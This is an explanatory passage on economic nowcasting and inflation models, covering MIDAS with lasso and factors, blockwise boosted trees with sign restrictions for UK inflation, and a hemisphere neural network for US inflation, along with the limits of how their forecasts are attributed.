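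MIDAS, or mixed data sampling, makes the coefficients on successive weeks or months follow a smooth curve. Four numbers describe each curve, so the total falls to 448. The lasso penalty can then drop a series or simplify its curve. The factors come from the monthly series and are not penalised. The equation contains the original series rather than their idiosyncratic components, as in the second row of the permits example.

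| Model | Period | Two months before quarter-end | One month before | At quarter-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors only | 2008–2019 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Sparse only | 2008–2019 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Both | 2008–2019 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Factors only | 2008–2022 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Sparse only | 2008–2022 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Both | 2008–2022 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

*Root mean squared error relative to a four-lag autoregression, from Beyhum and Striaukas. The longer period ends in the second quarter of 2022.*

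Before the pandemic, adding factors to the sparse model made almost no difference. The combined model's advantage comes from the ten quarters after 2019, which account for about 97 per cent of the autoregression's squared error over the whole period. In those quarters, the combined model's end-of-quarter predictions had a root mean squared error of about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the sparse model and 12.8 for the factor model. The collapse and rebound of mid-2020 dominate these figures. In both quarters the sparse model predicted too small a change, while the factor model's predictions were erratic.

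Factors would plausibly help when almost every series moves at once, but a single extraordinary episode, the pandemic, is weak evidence. Beyhum and Striaukas also nowcast the probability of recession and found that the combined model separated recessions from expansions best, though their test included only two recessions, one of them during the same pandemic.

They then replaced their estimated factors with published indexes. With the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index of business conditions, published by the Philadelphia Fed, the relative error at quarter-end was 0.26 over the whole period, compared with 0.25 for the estimated factors. With the Chicago Fed's activity index, it was 0.33 both at quarter-end and two months earlier, when the relative error for the estimated factors was 0.58. A forecaster who has to explain a nowcast can therefore use an aggregate measure with an established meaning,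 with little loss of accuracy, and keep the selected series alongside it.

### Groups chosen in advance

The forecaster can decide at the start which economic forces the model should contain, instead of estimating factors and then naming them. In *Blockwise boosted inflation*, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger do this for UK consumer prices with 54 monthly indicators from 1988 to 2024. Their blocks follow the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to expectations, spare capacity in the economy and costs.

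| Block | Main inputs | Effect on inflation that the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Inflation expectations, services prices, wages, time | Any |
| Global demand | Foreign output and trade, UK exports, oil demand | Stronger activity raises it |
| Domestic demand | UK output, retail sales, business surveys, labour market | Stronger activity raises it |
| Global supply | Foreign output, commodity prices, supply-chain pressure | Stronger activity lowers it, higher costs raise it |
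| Domestic supply | UK output, business surveys, labour market, producer, food and energy prices | Stronger activity lowers it, higher costs raise it |

The model is a form of boosting. It starts from the 2 per cent inflation target. Each round then adds one small tree per block, in random order, with each tree fitted to the remaining errors. A tree can combine series within its block but not across blocks. A block's contribution is the sum of its trees, so the forecaster needs Shapley values only to divide that contribution among the block's series.

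The model attributes most of the initial post-pandemic surge in inflation to global supply, which then fed into domestic supply. Domestic demand also contributed, mainly through the labour market. The trend rose later, as households' short-term inflation expectations climbed above 4 per cent. The relationships are strongly nonlinear. Vacancies and unemployment usually contributed almost nothing, but in 2022, when vacancies were unusually high relative to unemployment, individual labour-market indicators added 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

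Unlike principal components, the sign restrictions give a reason to describe movements as demand and supply rather than as activity and prices. When Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger put all the activity indicators in one block without restrictions, the block's contribution moved slowly and did not capture the fall in demand during the financial crisis.

But the signs alone don't determine how to divide the effect of an indicator that appears in two blocks. Suppose strong industrial production adds 0.3 points to the forecast through demand and subtracts 0.1 through supply. Adding 0.5 and subtracting 0.3 would satisfy the same restrictions and give the same forecast. The model's split depends on the training procedure and on the other indicators in each block.

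Training order matters for a similar reason. If two blocks contain the same information, the model attributes most of its effect to the block that trains first. Each tree corrects 2 per cent of the remaining error, so a block that trains alone for 100 rounds could fit up to 87 per cent of a shared pattern before the others start. Training the global blocks first increased their contributions and reduced the domestic ones. Training the trend first increased its contribution and reduced those of demand and supply. The overall prediction and the timing of each block's ups and downs barely changed. Random order, the default, is a reasonable compromise, much like averaging over orders in a Shapley value.

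The choice of blocks has similar effects. Without a trend block, the model attributed more to demand and supply but underestimated inflation in the early 1990s. Adding a block for financial conditions and another for monetary policy surprises reduced the contribution of supply after the financial crisis.

Goulet Coulombe's hemisphere neural network applies the same idea to US inflation, with a separate part of the network for each group of inputs. It also follows a Phillips curve, but it splits the effect of economic activity into an output gap (how far activity is above or below normal) and a slope (how strongly inflation responds to the gap). A gap of 3 with a slope of 0.2 contributes as much as a gap of 2 with a slope of 0.3, so the data determine the product more firmly than they determine the gap or the slope. Goulet Coulombe separates the two by assuming that the slope changes slowly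 while the gap follows the business cycle. Unlike the UK model, the network has no sign restrictions to distinguish demand from supply.

The blocks don't seem to make the UK forecasts worse. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test from 2000 to 2024, at horizons of up to a year, the model's root mean squared error was 10 to 25 per cent lower than an autoregression's. The model was roughly as accurate as lasso, and removing the blocks and sign restrictions didn't improve its accuracy. A forecaster can therefore explain the forecasts in economic terms without losing accuracy, but can't use that accuracy to show that the explanation is right.

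The account of the surge also benefits from hindsight. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger obtained it by cross-validation, so the model used to explain each month was estimated partly on data from later months. When estimated only on earlier data, the model predicted too little inflation because it estimated smaller contributions from global supply and domestic demand.
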